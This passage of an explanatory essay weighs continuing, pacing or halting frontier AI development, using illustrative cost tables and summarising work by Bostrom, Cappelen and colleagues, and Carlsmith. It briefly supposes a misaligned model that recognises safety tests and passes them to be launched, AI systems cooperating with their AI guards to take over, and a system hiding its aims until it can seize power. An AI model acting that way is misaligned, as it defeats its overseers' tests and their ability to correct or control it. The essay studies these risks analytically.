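
1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this 1% limit is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. It thinks companies might still find the limit extremely hard to meet.

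Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a rival country, six months behind the leader. If the leader slows down alone and late, its own risk can fall while the world's rises, because the rival catches up just as models become most dangerous. A pause by both countries lowers the risk for each. But if chips keep accumulating, a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost for about 19 months, or about 32 if that cost halves.

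### Continuing, pacing and halting compared

The numbers in the next two tables are invented to illustrate how the considerations combine. A permanent loss of human control counts as 100 points of harm, so one point is as bad as a 1% chance of that outcome.

Continuing frontier development has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and pacing it lowers that to 5%. A halt has a 10% chance of failing and setting off a hurried race, which would then have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

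| | Continue | Pace | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the option fails | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Harm if it fails | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Benefits lost or delayed | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Value of keeping the choice open | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Total cost | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The value of keeping the choice open is what people can expect to gain by changing course when they learn more. If pacing gives a 10% chance of discovering an unexpected danger in time, and stopping then saves 10 points, the option to stop is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. If a halt gives a 50% chance of learning early that development can safely resume, and resuming recovers 4 of the 8 points lost to delay, the option to resume is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.

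Pacing costs least with these numbers, but changing one assumption can reverse the ranking.

| Change | Continue | Pace | Halt | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 8 | Pace |
| All the danger is a tenth as great | 1 | 2.4 | 6.2 | Continue |
| All the danger is three times as great | 30 | 14 | 12 | Halt |
| Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger | 10 | 11 | 8 | Halt |
| Delay costs five times as much | 10 | 14 | 32 | Continue |
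| Delay costs a tenth as much | 10 | 4.2 | 2.6 | Halt |
| The halt fails 30% of the time | 10 | 6 | 12 | Pace |

If the overall level of danger varies and the other assumptions stay fixed, continuing is best when its risk is below about 3%, halting is best when that risk is above 20%, and pacing is best in between. But if the halt failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, pacing would be better than halting at every level of danger. Someone can therefore be very worried about AI and still oppose a halt, if they expect enough hidden chips or secret research to undermine it.

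The comparison favors the halt in one respect, because it assumes that a halt that holds will end safely. Any danger that remained when development resumed would add to the halt's risk. The comparison also leaves out the ways a pause could backfire. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that pausing too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again later. A national security exemption could move AI development into the military, with less public oversight. A temporary halt could also become permanent, which would forfeit the value of keeping the choice open.

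That value also depends on people acting on what they learn. Bostrom models a series of safety tests and finds that the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, rather than to set a fixed date. But a misaligned model that recognized the tests could pass them all, and following the policy would then mean launching it sooner.

### How much delay costs

Much of the disagreement about the cost of delay comes down to whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately, instead of never, then raises average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

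(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Few people would accept a 97% risk, and Bostrom doesn't recommend launching no matter how great the danger. In his models that include the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best choice is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years.

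A simple rule helps explain why such models recommend short delays. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarizes it, recommends waiting as long as the proportional improvement in safety exceeds the background risk. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. If humanity otherwise faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, waiting improves its chance of survival. But someone expected to live another 40 years has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so waiting reduces that person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence.

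In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for focusing only on people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges leaving future generations for later work, but including them could reverse his conclusion. If extinction also prevents billions of future lives, a delay of a few decades does very little harm by comparison. This matches the row of the table where a halt is the better option because delay does little harm.

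The choice also depends on attitudes to risk, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still make opposite choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a planner who weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. When θ, a measure of the planner's risk aversion, is above 1, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth, but accepts much more when θ is 1 or less.

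In Bostrom's models, the best option is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argues that researchers will learn fastest when they can study the real system. But a company would have to hold a finished superintelligence safely while studying it, which OpenAI couldn't do with much weaker models in July 2026.

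### A climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that safeguards could make the eventual harm worse. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

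1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safeguards raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion seems highly implausible. They don't apply the reasoning to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous.

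They consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Others would limit the damage, so that a more powerful system's failure need not be worse. Holists say people should consider all the consequences of a safeguard, not just its effect on the first failure.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety also requires increasing precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if AI improved protection as fast as it increased danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems were powerful enough.

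The premise that failure is certain depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, failure will happen eventually. People are unreliable, which is a good reason to worry that the risk has such a minimum. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, there is about a 98% chance that no failure ever happens, so the argument's premise is false.

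The worry matters even if failure isn't certain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI without safeguards soon causes a failure with a harm of 10, while AI with safeguards has a chance q of causing a later failure with a harm of 100. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, the safeguards reduce expected harm only if q is below 10%, since 100q must be less than 10. Safeguards could therefore make failure less likely and still increase expected harm.

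The argument is also weaker if people learn from small failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safeguards make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so looking at many climbs doesn't help. Their reply overlooks that a lesson from one climb could make a fall less likely on the next. The intrusions of 2026 fell far short of 10,000 deaths, yet OpenAI and Anthropic changed their monitoring and training because of them.

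The paper concedes that some safeguards, like handles fixed to a rock face, both prevent falls and soften them. Containment may likewise stop an attack or limit how far it spreads.

In a LessWrong discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the paper overlooks halting development, which many people worried about AI consider the main safety measure. The premise that safeguards make AI more powerful by the time it fails doesn't apply to a halt, at least while the halt lasts. Someone who accepted the other premises would therefore have a better reason to stop development than to continue it without safeguards. The paper does mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument.

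### When the choice is binary

People face a simple choice between building and not building if a single step could be irreversible, they would get no warning before taking it, and they could not partially restrain development. If any of these conditions does not hold, they have other options.

One commenter on *Irretrievability* illustrates irreversibility with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people have time to send a mission, observe the result and send another, they can fail and try again before the asteroid arrives. If their only defense is a shield close to Earth, they can't test it until the asteroid arrives, and they won't get another attempt if it fails. Training a superintelligence would be like relying on the shield if the system could stop people from trying again after a failure.

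Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* places the threshold at the point where AI could take over if it tried. He thinks people may be able to stop any single system from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. A group of systems that could cooperate, such as an AI and its AI guards, would be harder to stop. Separate AI systems could also overwhelm people without cooperating, by seizing power at about the same time. If their attempts came months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one before the next.

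Even an irreversible step can go well the first time. Carlsmith points out that engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt, after learning enough from safer work. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether work on weaker AI can teach developers enough.

Scher and colleagues proposed cautious limits because the threshold is uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't by itself make the choice binary, because developers could still see warning signs before reaching the threshold. The incidents of 2026 gave them some warning.

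In 2026, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic delayed its next model, so partial restraint was also possible. Partial restraint could become impractical if rivals don't join in, or if governments can verify a complete stop but can't agree on which further steps are safe.

Developers of the 2026 models therefore did not have to choose only between guardrails and a halt. The choice could become binary for a system that might hide its aims until it could take over, leaving no time for correction. Even then, the decision would be whether to train that system, and developers who declined could keep using and studying their existing models.
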